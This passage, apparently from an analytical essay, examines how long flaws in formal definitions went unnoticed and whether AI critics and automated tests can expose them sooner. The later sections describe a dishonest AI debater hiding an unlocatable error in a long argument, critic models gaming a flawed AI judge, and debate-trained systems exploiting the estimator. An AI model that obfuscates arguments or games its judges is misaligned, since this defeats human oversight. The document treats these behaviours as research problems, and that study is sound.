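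In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition to handle such cases. It describes a situation with variables, such as whether Suzy throws and whether her rock hits, and equations that connect them. An event counts as a cause if it passes the but-for test in some suitable imagined variation of what happened. Suzy's throw passes if we imagine that Billy doesn't throw.

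Billy's throw would also pass if we could simply imagine that Suzy doesn't throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore required that, in the imagined variation, the effect still follow from the cause even if we set other variables back to their actual values. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we keep that fact while imagining that only Billy throws, the bottle survives, so his throw isn't a cause.

Two years later Pearl and Mark Hopkins published a counterexample in which a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In their example, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. A's loading the gun plainly didn't cause the death. But the definition lets us imagine a variation in which B shoots and C doesn't, where the prisoner dies only if A loaded the gun, so A's act counts as a cause.

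Halpern and Pearl changed the definition in the 2005 journal version, also requiring the effect to follow even if we undid any part of the imagined change. If we undo B's shot while C still holds fire, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's act no longer counts as a cause. But Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that he and Pearl had been wrong to claim that the new version kept a useful mathematical property of the old one, that a cause is always a single event.

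More counterexamples appeared in 2005 and 2007. For years Halpern dealt with them by adding variables to the description of a case or assumptions about what normally happens. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), he admits that these answers weren't always satisfactory and changes the definition again. We may now hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause, because if we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle breaks only if she throws.

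The simpler definition departs from ordinary usage in some cases. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. The earlier versions count the lightning as a cause, because they let us imagine there was no match, in which case the fire would have depended on the lightning. The 2015 version doesn't, because the match was in fact dropped and would have burned the forest without the lightning. It counts only the lightning and the match together as a cause. Halpern answers that what people ordinarily call a cause is often a part of a cause in his sense, though not everyone judging the definition will be satisfied by that.

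Critics found defects in both earlier versions of the definition of causation within about two years, but ten years passed before Halpern replaced the second. He proves that all three versions agree about single events that pass the but-for test. Beyond that, he says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is right, and he can hope at most to show that it is useful. Without a test of correctness, whoever proposed a definition can usually find another way to describe a troublesome case.

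### Pareto optimality and AIXI

In 2000, Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computing power. To justify calling it ideal, Hutter needed a standard of optimality that it met.

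One standard Hutter used was Pareto optimality, a concept from economics. A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible history. Let V(π, ν) be the expected total reward of policy π in environment ν. π is Pareto optimal if no other policy π′ has a V(π′, ν) that is at least V(π, ν) in every environment and greater in at least one. This requirement looks sensible, since an agent that fails it gives up reward in some environment without gaining any in another. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets it.

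In 2015, Jan Leike and his doctoral supervisor, Hutter, proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

To see why, take an agent that always presses the left button. Any rival that earns a different reward in some environment must at some point press another button after a history the two agents share. Some environment produces this history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent presses left at that moment and nothing if it doesn't. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well as the first agent in every environment. The same argument works for every such rival and any starting policy, however foolish.

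The proof shows that Pareto optimality is no evidence that AIXI is a good agent, because every policy is Pareto optimal, though it doesn't show that AIXI is a bad one. Hutter had also proposed a stricter version that balances an agent's gains in some environments against its losses in others. He and Leike showed that the result depends entirely on how much weight each environment gets. AIXI comes out best under its own weights, but a different choice can favour another policy.

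The defect stayed hidden for 13 years, although the proof uses nothing that Hutter lacked in 2002. People knew that AIXI met the standard and apparently didn't ask what else did. The experts who approved a software specification that an empty list satisfies seem to have made the same mistake. Leike and Hutter reached the question indirectly, while studying how much AIXI's behaviour depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. They found that a bad choice of language can make AIXI behave terribly, so its other guarantees mattered more. Once they had the proof, there was little to dispute, particularly as Hutter had helped to write it.

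### Knowledge as justified true belief

In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* In one of its two examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

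Gettier was criticizing two recent definitions. In 1956 A. J. Ayer had defined knowing something as being sure of it, having the right to be sure, and being correct. Roderick Chisholm offered a similar definition in 1957, with "adequate evidence" in place of the right to be sure. Both seemed to distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. According to an often-told story, Gettier wrote the paper because he needed publications to get tenure.

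Philosophers mostly accepted the examples within months. Michael Clark published a repair before the end of 1963, requiring that the belief not rest on anything false. Two other philosophers published counterexamples to it the following year. In 1983 Robert Shope devoted a book to the attempts made by then. Much later, *Expert or Esoteric?* found less agreement outside philosophy.

Gettier published his counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief in 1963, seven years after Ayer's book gave a version of it. Gettier also mentioned Plato, and counting from him would make the delay more than 2,300 years, but the *Theaetetus* considers and rejects the idea that knowledge is true belief with an account.

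Some historians doubt that the definition was ever the traditional view. Alvin Plantinga remarked in 1993 that explicit statements of it from before Gettier are hard to find. In 2015 Julien Dutant called the usual story a legend. On his account, many earlier philosophers thought that knowledge required certainty or some infallible sign of truth, and Smith had neither. If this is right, the definition was fairly new, and a simple counterexample to it was found within a decade rather than after two thousand years.

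Others had already described similar cases. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described someone reading the correct time from a stopped clock, although he used the case only to show that true belief isn't enough for knowledge. In the eighth century the Indian philosopher Dharmottara imagined a traveller who sees a mirage and concludes that there is water ahead. There is water there, but it is hidden under a rock. As with k-anonymity, the delay was partly due to the time it took someone to connect an old case with a new definition.

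### How the cases compare

| Definition | Published | Defect published | Delay | Who showed it | How fast others agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-anonymity, as a definition of privacy | 2002 (first version 1998) | 2006 (discussed in 1999) | 4 years from 2002 | Other computer scientists | Researchers quickly; many users still haven't |
| IND-CPA, for approximate encryption | 1984 (CKKS in 2017) | 2020 | 36 years, or 3 from CKKS | Other cryptographers | Weeks |
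| Causation, first version | 2001 | 2003 | 2 years | One of its authors and a colleague | Its authors revised it by 2005 |
| Causation, second version | 2005 | 2005–2007 | 0–2 years | Other researchers | Halpern replaced it in 2015 |
| Pareto optimality, for AIXI | 2002 | 2015 | 13 years | Hutter and his student | At once, by proof |
| Knowledge as justified true belief | 1956 | 1963 | 7 years | Another philosopher | Months, among philosophers |

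These cases mostly support Christiano's claim that a correct objection is easy to confirm. A reader can follow Alice's reasoning about Bob, the story of Smith's coins or the proof about Pareto optimality in a few minutes. Finding the same objections took years, even for experts, some of whom had written the definitions. The exception is the second version of the causation definition. Critics produced counterexamples to it at once, and the argument was about how much they mattered.

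### What caused the delays

The defect in the encryption definition is the only one that clearly took a new kind of case to expose. A careful reader in 1984 might have noticed the assumption that decryption is exact, but would have had little reason to object to it. For the other definitions, readers had the information they needed to find the defect from the start. A reader of Sweeney's paper, for example, could have found it just by looking at the last column of her table.

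The definition of k-anonymity stayed the same while people's use of it changed. A table that hides which record is Bob's may be good enough for a researcher worried that records could be matched to voter lists, but not for a hospital that has promised to keep his illness secret. Similarly, Li and Micciancio's proof for exact encryption schemes assumed that decryption practically never fails, so developers who allowed more failures to gain speed were relying on the result outside its conditions. A change of use is easy to miss because nobody has to edit the definition, so nobody has a reason to review it.

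A reader judging whether a definition of privacy is adequate has no obvious place to begin. Thinking like an attacker gives her a specific goal, such as learning a patient's diagnosis, and a clear way to tell whether she has reached it. Security researchers also build careers on breaking things. But this helps only if they pursue the right goal. Sweeney thought like an attacker and found three ways to identify people, but she wasn't trying to learn a patient's diagnosis without identifying the record.

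A proof can also discourage people from looking for defects. CKKS provably met the standard definition, AIXI was provably Pareto optimal, and exact schemes were provably as secure under the new definition as under the old one. All three proofs were correct under their assumptions, but people misunderstood what they showed. In AIXI's case, someone discovered this only by trying to prove a different theorem.

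The number of people looking for a defect probably mattered a great deal. Very few researchers worked on the theory of AIXI in the years after 2002, and that may explain why the defect stayed hidden for 13 years better than any difficulty in the proof. The repaired definitions support this, because they tended to fail sooner than the originals. ℓ-diversity and Clark's definition of knowledge each lasted about a year, and the second definition of causation hardly lasted at all. The repairs weren't obviously worse than the definitions they replaced, but by then people knew there was a problem, and many were competing to find the next counterexample.

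If attention matters this much, years are a poor measure of how hard a defect is to find. A hundred philosophers writing about knowledge for one year may do more checking than three specialists in a decade. The hours that able people spent looking would be a better measure, but nobody recorded them.

### Defects that nobody has found

The table includes only defects that somebody has found. If a definition published in 2002 has a defect that nobody will discover until 2060, the table can't include it. We therefore can't conclude from the average delay that defects usually come to light within a few years.

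Leaving out undiscovered defects can badly distort the average delay before discovery. Suppose half of all defects are easy to find, with an average delay of two years, and half are hard, with an average of 50 years, and that each defect's chance of discovery stays constant from year to year. Ten years after publication, people will have discovered 99% of the easy defects but only 18% of the hard ones. A historian who averages the delays for the discovered defects will get about 2.4 years, while the true average for all defects is 26.

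For the same reason, a definition that has survived ten years of scrutiny isn't necessarily sound. Suppose that, at publication, it is equally likely to be sound, to have one easy defect or to have one hard defect. If nobody has found a defect after ten years, an easy one is almost ruled out, but the chance of a hard one is still about 45%, and the chance that the definition is sound has risen only from 33% to 55%. This calculation assumes people keep looking, which they often don't once they have accepted a definition.

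Other biases make the recorded delays too long. Defects that authors or referees catch before publication leave no trace, and there may be many of them. Polemarchus's definitions of justice lasted a few minutes each, and we know about them only because Plato wrote the conversation down. People also prefer to retell stories in which experts overlooked something simple for a long time. The claim that philosophers accepted a faulty definition of knowledge from Plato to Gettier is more memorable than the claim that two books from the 1950s contained a mistake, and it is repeated more often than the evidence justifies.

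We can't tell which of these biases is stronger, so the five cases don't give even a rough estimate of the typical delay. They do show that a serious defect can survive for years in a short definition that many experts have read. We can't estimate from them how often this happens, because nobody has counted the sound definitions published over the same period. The cases also don't cover the opposite error, in which a good judge hesitates to accept a correct definition, as Gödel did with Church's.

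The cases also come from fields where researchers gain credit for publishing counterexamples. A company's definition of hate speech may have only a handful of expert readers, and one who notices a defect may mention it in a meeting or quietly work around it. Such defects could stay hidden for more or less time than those in research, and usually no publication would show when they were found.

A fairer study would choose a set of definitions before anyone knew which had defects, have people search them all equally hard for defects, and count the definitions in which none were found as well as those in which some were. Browning and colleagues came close to this when they rechecked all their formal statements, including those nobody had complained about.

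## Whether AI critics and testing in use reveal defects sooner

A company's definition of hate speech may have few expert readers, but the company can ask an AI model to look for defects as often as it likes. Nobody in the dispute has much confidence in a person reading alone. Leike's 2022 plan gave the human judge an AI assistant from the start. Wentworth objected that the assistant might miss the central confusion in a theory and report no defects.

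A critic searches for defects so that the judge doesn't have to. The experts who approved a specification that the empty list satisfies would only have had to check that one case if a critic had pointed it out. The judge still has to tell good objections from bad ones.

### From summaries to harder material

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did without help. The models were primitive by today's standards, but the task was also easy, because a reader can check a summary for omissions against the original text. There is no such text for checking a definition of hate speech.

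Recchia and colleagues collected harder material, some of it sound and some flawed, in subjects including medicine, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with exact grammatical rules. They asked models whether each item was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it. In several subjects they also asked human experts, who worked without an AI critic.

| Material | Sound items accepted | Flawed items rejected | Flawed items with the right error named |
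|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 92% | 44% | 34% |
| Legal arguments, by sentence | 96% | 82% | 59% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 93% | 92% | 60% |
| Surgical arguments, by sentence | 92% | 90% | 85% |
| Arguments about Lojban grammar, by sentence | 99% | 87% | 87% |

In the medical row, clinicians accepted more than half of the flawed answers, which shows the same bias towards approval as the capture-the-flag experiment. The questions were unusually hard, because the researchers had mostly chosen ones that a version of GPT-4 got wrong. But the clinicians could search the internet, and they reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question.

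In law, the expert often knew that a sentence was wrong but gave a different reason from the accepted one. Some of these mismatches may come from the scoring, since a language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error. GPT-4o, one of the models in the study, was about as good as its best rivals at telling flawed science solutions from sound ones, but much worse at locating the error. When a critic can't locate the error, the judge has no specific claim to check.

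Most of the models, all since replaced by newer ones, did better than the single clinician, but none came close to the expert on Lojban. Both models and people had great trouble with arguments that reached the right conclusion through bad reasoning. In one set of such arguments about computer programs, the human experts named the right error only 26% of the time. A definition can likewise classify every test post correctly because all the hateful ones happen to contain a slur, and a critic who looks only at the verdicts will find nothing wrong.

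### How well models judge objections now

In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA, their collection of rated critiques, with two other tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of the score, and a consistency test makes up 20%. A model fails the consistency test if, for example, it gives a claim a 30% chance of being true but gives that claim and a second one a 40% chance of both being true. Multiple-choice questions on decision theory make up the remaining 20%.

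The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 ± 2.1. The highest achievable score was estimated at about 91, since even a perfect judge would get only about 85 on LMCA (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so later models probably do better.

Opus 5's 73.6 is a combined score from three tests, not the percentage of arguments it judged correctly. Its LMCA score was somewhere between 56, the minimum it would have needed even with full marks on the other two tests, and the ceiling of 85. The index measures only how well models judge objections that someone else has written. Cooper and colleagues can test how well models write objections by having a second model rate them, but they haven't yet added this to the index. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model can help a reviewer sort objections than that it can find one she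 has missed.

Models can give fluent justifications when they misjudge an objection. Cooper and colleagues reprint the reasoning Claude Opus 4 gave for scoring the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument highly. It correctly states that the first premise only describes what someone believes, but still concludes that the premise contains a hidden moral claim. A hurried reviewer could easily have accepted this reasoning.

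*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested whether training could correct such mistakes in a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B. Before training, it scored 29% of the 58 nearly worthless model-written critiques at 0.9 or higher, but only 10% of the 42 equally poor human-written ones. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, it scored no critique in either group that high.

The model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good argument. But LMCA used AI judges to help choose the model-written critiques, so these may be unusually likely to fool AI judges. The difference between 29% and 10% could therefore overstate the bias, and it is based on only about 17 critiques in one group and four in the other.

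The model also got better at ranking critiques, so the training did more than teach it to give lower scores. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised phrases. However, finding no errors among 58 critiques is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. One person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of LMCA, so a model trained on it will tend to learn her mistakes along with her good judgement.

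Even a small error rate becomes a problem if a critic learns to exploit it. If the trained judge overrates one worthless objection in 100, a critic that writes 1,000 worthless objections and submits only the highest-scoring ones will submit about ten, all of them overrated. The researchers want to use their judge to train other models, and they expect those models to find ways to score well without reasoning better. Training models on human approval has the same problem, but a model can try far more objections on an AI judge than on a person.

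### Arguments too tangled to check

A critic may know that something is wrong without being able to say where. This problem came up in research on debate, a method in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person decides who is right. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported experiments in which people played the AI systems and argued about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate.

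Their simplest example uses a very large number that isn't prime. Quick tests can prove this without finding the number's factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could find a factor by repeatedly changing X to halve the range, but finding a factor of a number this large is thought to be extremely hard.

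Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for the dishonest debater. He picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, and he repeats this many times. If his answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024, so his argument almost certainly contains a false step. Neither he nor his opponent knows which step it is, and the judge can't easily tell such an argument from a long honest one. If one of 200 steps is false, checking 20 at random will find it only 10% of the time.

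A counterexample to a definition is usually too short for anyone to hide anything in it this way, so obfuscation is mainly a danger in certifying a definition. Suppose an author divides all posts into 200 kinds and argues, for each kind, that the definition treats it correctly. A critic who suspects that one of the 200 arguments fails may not know which one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a partial solution. One system, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the error. Alice then picks an estimate that she says is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim. At each stage the judge checks whether Bob's new estimates fit his earlier one, and at the end judges a single small claim directly. If Alice is lying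 and doesn't know where her own error is, Bob can choose estimates that she can beat only by luck, so she gains nothing on average.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, which means that small changes in Bob's estimates don't change the conclusion. The argument about 200 kinds of post isn't stable. If its parts are independent and Bob thinks each is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole argument has an 82% chance of being right, but that falls to 13% if he thinks each is 99% likely. In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the work, Barnes pointed out that arguments in which every step has to be correct aren't stable in this sense. She didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is, and Irving agreed. The method still discourages lying when arguments are unstable, but it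 could leave an author unable to certify a sound definition.

The theory may also be hard to put into practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained systems to play this game, and the systems learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stopped giving useful information.

Irving added that Bob has to know whatever Alice knows, for instance because they are copies of the same model, or Alice could hide an error that Bob would never suspect. Using copies protects against a dishonest author but makes honest mistakes harder to catch, because two copies of a model tend to overlook the same cases. A company worried about both could use one critic that is a copy of the author and another from a different developer. Neither critic would help with a mistake that people also make. Irving accepts that systematic human bias can defeat debate, because the method only extends the judgements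 people already make.

### Running a definition over many cases

A company can also apply a definition to many cases and look at the results. Allen did this with GPT-4 in 2023, in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*. He tested three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman", each on 100 entries from Wikidata, a public database. Wikidata classified half of the entries as examples of the concept. For each entry, the model read the definition and a short description of the entry, wrote a rationale, and answered yes or no. Its answers agreed closely with Wikidata, with a kappa between 0.92 and 0.96.

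The International Astronomical Union's final definition, which requires a planet to orbit the Sun, scored highest for "planet". Applying it, GPT-4 accepted 49 of the 50 entries that Wikidata listed as planets. But only eight known bodies meet that definition, so at least 41 of those answers were wrong. GPT-4 presumably read "the Sun" as "a star". It was prompted to argue that the entry was a planet, which may have encouraged this reading.

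A literal reading would have shown at once that the definition excludes every planet outside the solar system. The model read the definition generously, which hid this defect and produced nearly perfect agreement. One rationale, for a brown dwarf that Wikidata had listed as a planet, did include the remark that nothing in the description placed the object in orbit around the Sun. A reviewer would learn more from rationales like this one than from the score.

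One of the three definitions of "woman" is a dictionary's "adult female human being", another depends on how people identify themselves, and the third, by the philosopher Sally Haslanger, requires that society subordinate the person because of her perceived sex. Although they differ greatly, their scores were almost the same, so a test on ordinary entries gave no reason to prefer any of them. Across all six definitions there were 18 disagreements with Wikidata. Allen attributed 12 to the database and six to the model.

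The number of cases also matters, since 100 random posts will usually miss a rare mistake. Language models make it practical to test 100,000 posts, but somebody still has to decide which verdicts are mistakes. One way to reduce that work is to run two rival definitions over the same posts and read only those on which they disagree.

### Questions with known answers

Software has a better source of right answers, because engineers can look at what a program does. Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, used this to test plain-language specifications of existing programs. One model wrote questions and took the answers from the code. In an invented example, the question is what discount an order of exactly 1,000 gets, and the code gives 15%. The model answered the same questions from the specification alone. A wrong answer, such as 20%, exposed a false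 statement in the specification, and a question it couldn't answer exposed a gap. The model used these failures to revise the specification, and the researchers measured progress on 911 other questions that it never saw while revising.

Over seven revisions of the specifications for 15 programs, the share of these hidden questions with matching answers rose from 59% to 89%. Most of the gain came from the first revision. Each revision also broke things that had been right, and the last one fixed 21 answers and spoiled 21 others. If F is the share of right answers, π the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, and r the share of right answers that it spoils, the next share is

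(1 − r)F + π(1 − F).

Progress stops when gains equal losses, at F = π/(π + r). In the last revision of 13 of the programs, π was about 0.37 and r about 0.03, so the limit was near 93%. Drucker and Mahowald ran everyday definitions through 50 rounds of repair, and those definitions may have stopped improving for a similar reason.

Reusing the same questions in every revision made the results look better than they were. The specifications scored 3.7 percentage points higher on the reused questions than on the hidden ones, but the gap was 0.1 points when the model wrote new questions each time. When Erata and colleagues worded questions about the same 90 facts in two ways, the answers matched 22% of the time with one wording and 44% with the other. In the main experiment, a single model wrote the questions, judged the answers and revised the text, so it could have repeated the same misreading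 at every stage.

A company has no correct definition of hate speech to compare a proposed one with, but it may have several thousand past decisions it still stands by, and it could test the proposed definition against those. Decisions that the definition would reverse are possible counterexamples, and cases it doesn't settle show where it is vague. The company should keep some of the decisions hidden from whoever revises the definition.

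### Proving what a definition should imply

In mathematics and computer science, people can test a definition by trying to prove something that ought to follow from it. Suppose someone had tried in 2002 to prove that a k-anonymous table keeps each patient's diagnosis private. The definition guarantees that Alice can't tell which row is Bob's. To conclude that she can't learn his diagnosis, we also need the matching rows to contain at least two different diagnoses. The definition doesn't guarantee this, so the proof fails, and we can see from the missing step that a table whose matching rows all have the same diagnosis is a counterexample.

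This works only if somebody chooses the right theorem. The repaired definition, ℓ-diversity, would pass the test just described, but it still failed once Alice knew who had recently had a flu shot. A successful proof can also mean very little, as when Hutter proved that AIXI was Pareto optimal. Trying to prove the same thing about an obviously bad agent, such as one that always presses the left button, would have helped reveal this. AI systems can attempt many such proofs, including ones nobody would bother to try by hand.

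### Which delays could become shorter

None of these studies measured how long a defect in a definition stayed hidden. The nearest evidence comes from Browning and colleagues, whose AI models found mistakes in formal statements just after an expert review had missed them. Without the models, those mistakes might have gone unnoticed for years, until someone relied on the statements.

AI critics would probably help most with definitions that few people are examining. A model asked each year to find fault with the theory of AIXI might well have found the defect in its optimality standard before 2015. But running one model 100 times wouldn't produce the same range of criticism as asking 100 readers with different training.

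Automated tests have a particular advantage when people start using an unchanged definition for something new, because a company can schedule a test to run every month on recent cases. The company would have to update the test's goal as well as the cases. For example, a monthly check that nobody could match rows in a table to a voter list would never have revealed that Alice could learn Bob's diagnosis.

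Some defects show up only in a new kind of case, and testing can't reveal them until such cases exist. But an AI critic could have attacked CKKS as soon as it appeared in 2017, and might have saved most of the three years it took to find the defect. AI critics would have helped less with the second definition of causation, because counterexamples to it were never hard to find.

### When waiting for a failure is unsafe

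Li and Micciancio harmed no one when they showed that CKKS leaked its key, because they broke it on their own computers. Other failures would do too much harm to wait for. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the Alignment Team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works but may kill the patient. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it does in a person.

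The note applies this to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Nobody can test such research by releasing a dangerous system, so reviewers have to rely on less direct evidence, such as whether the work looks good to them. The same problem affects a definition of "safe" that a developer uses to decide which systems to release. If the definition wrongly counts a dangerous system as safe, the error might not become clear until the system causes a disaster.

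Most definitions can be partly tested before anyone acts on them. A company can apply a new definition of hate speech to live posts for a month without removing any, and have people check a sample of the classifications. This would reveal many misclassified posts at little risk, but it wouldn't show how people would reword their posts to get around the rule once the company enforced it.

The corresponding test for AI systems is to try a definition of "safe" on weaker models first. One reader of the note was fairly optimistic about this, because each new model has so far differed only a little from the last. The note treats this as an open question. If a definition works for weaker models only because they lack some ability, testing it on them would not reveal the defect, just as comparing the two definitions of "prime" on whole numbers, where they always agree, would not reveal how they differ.
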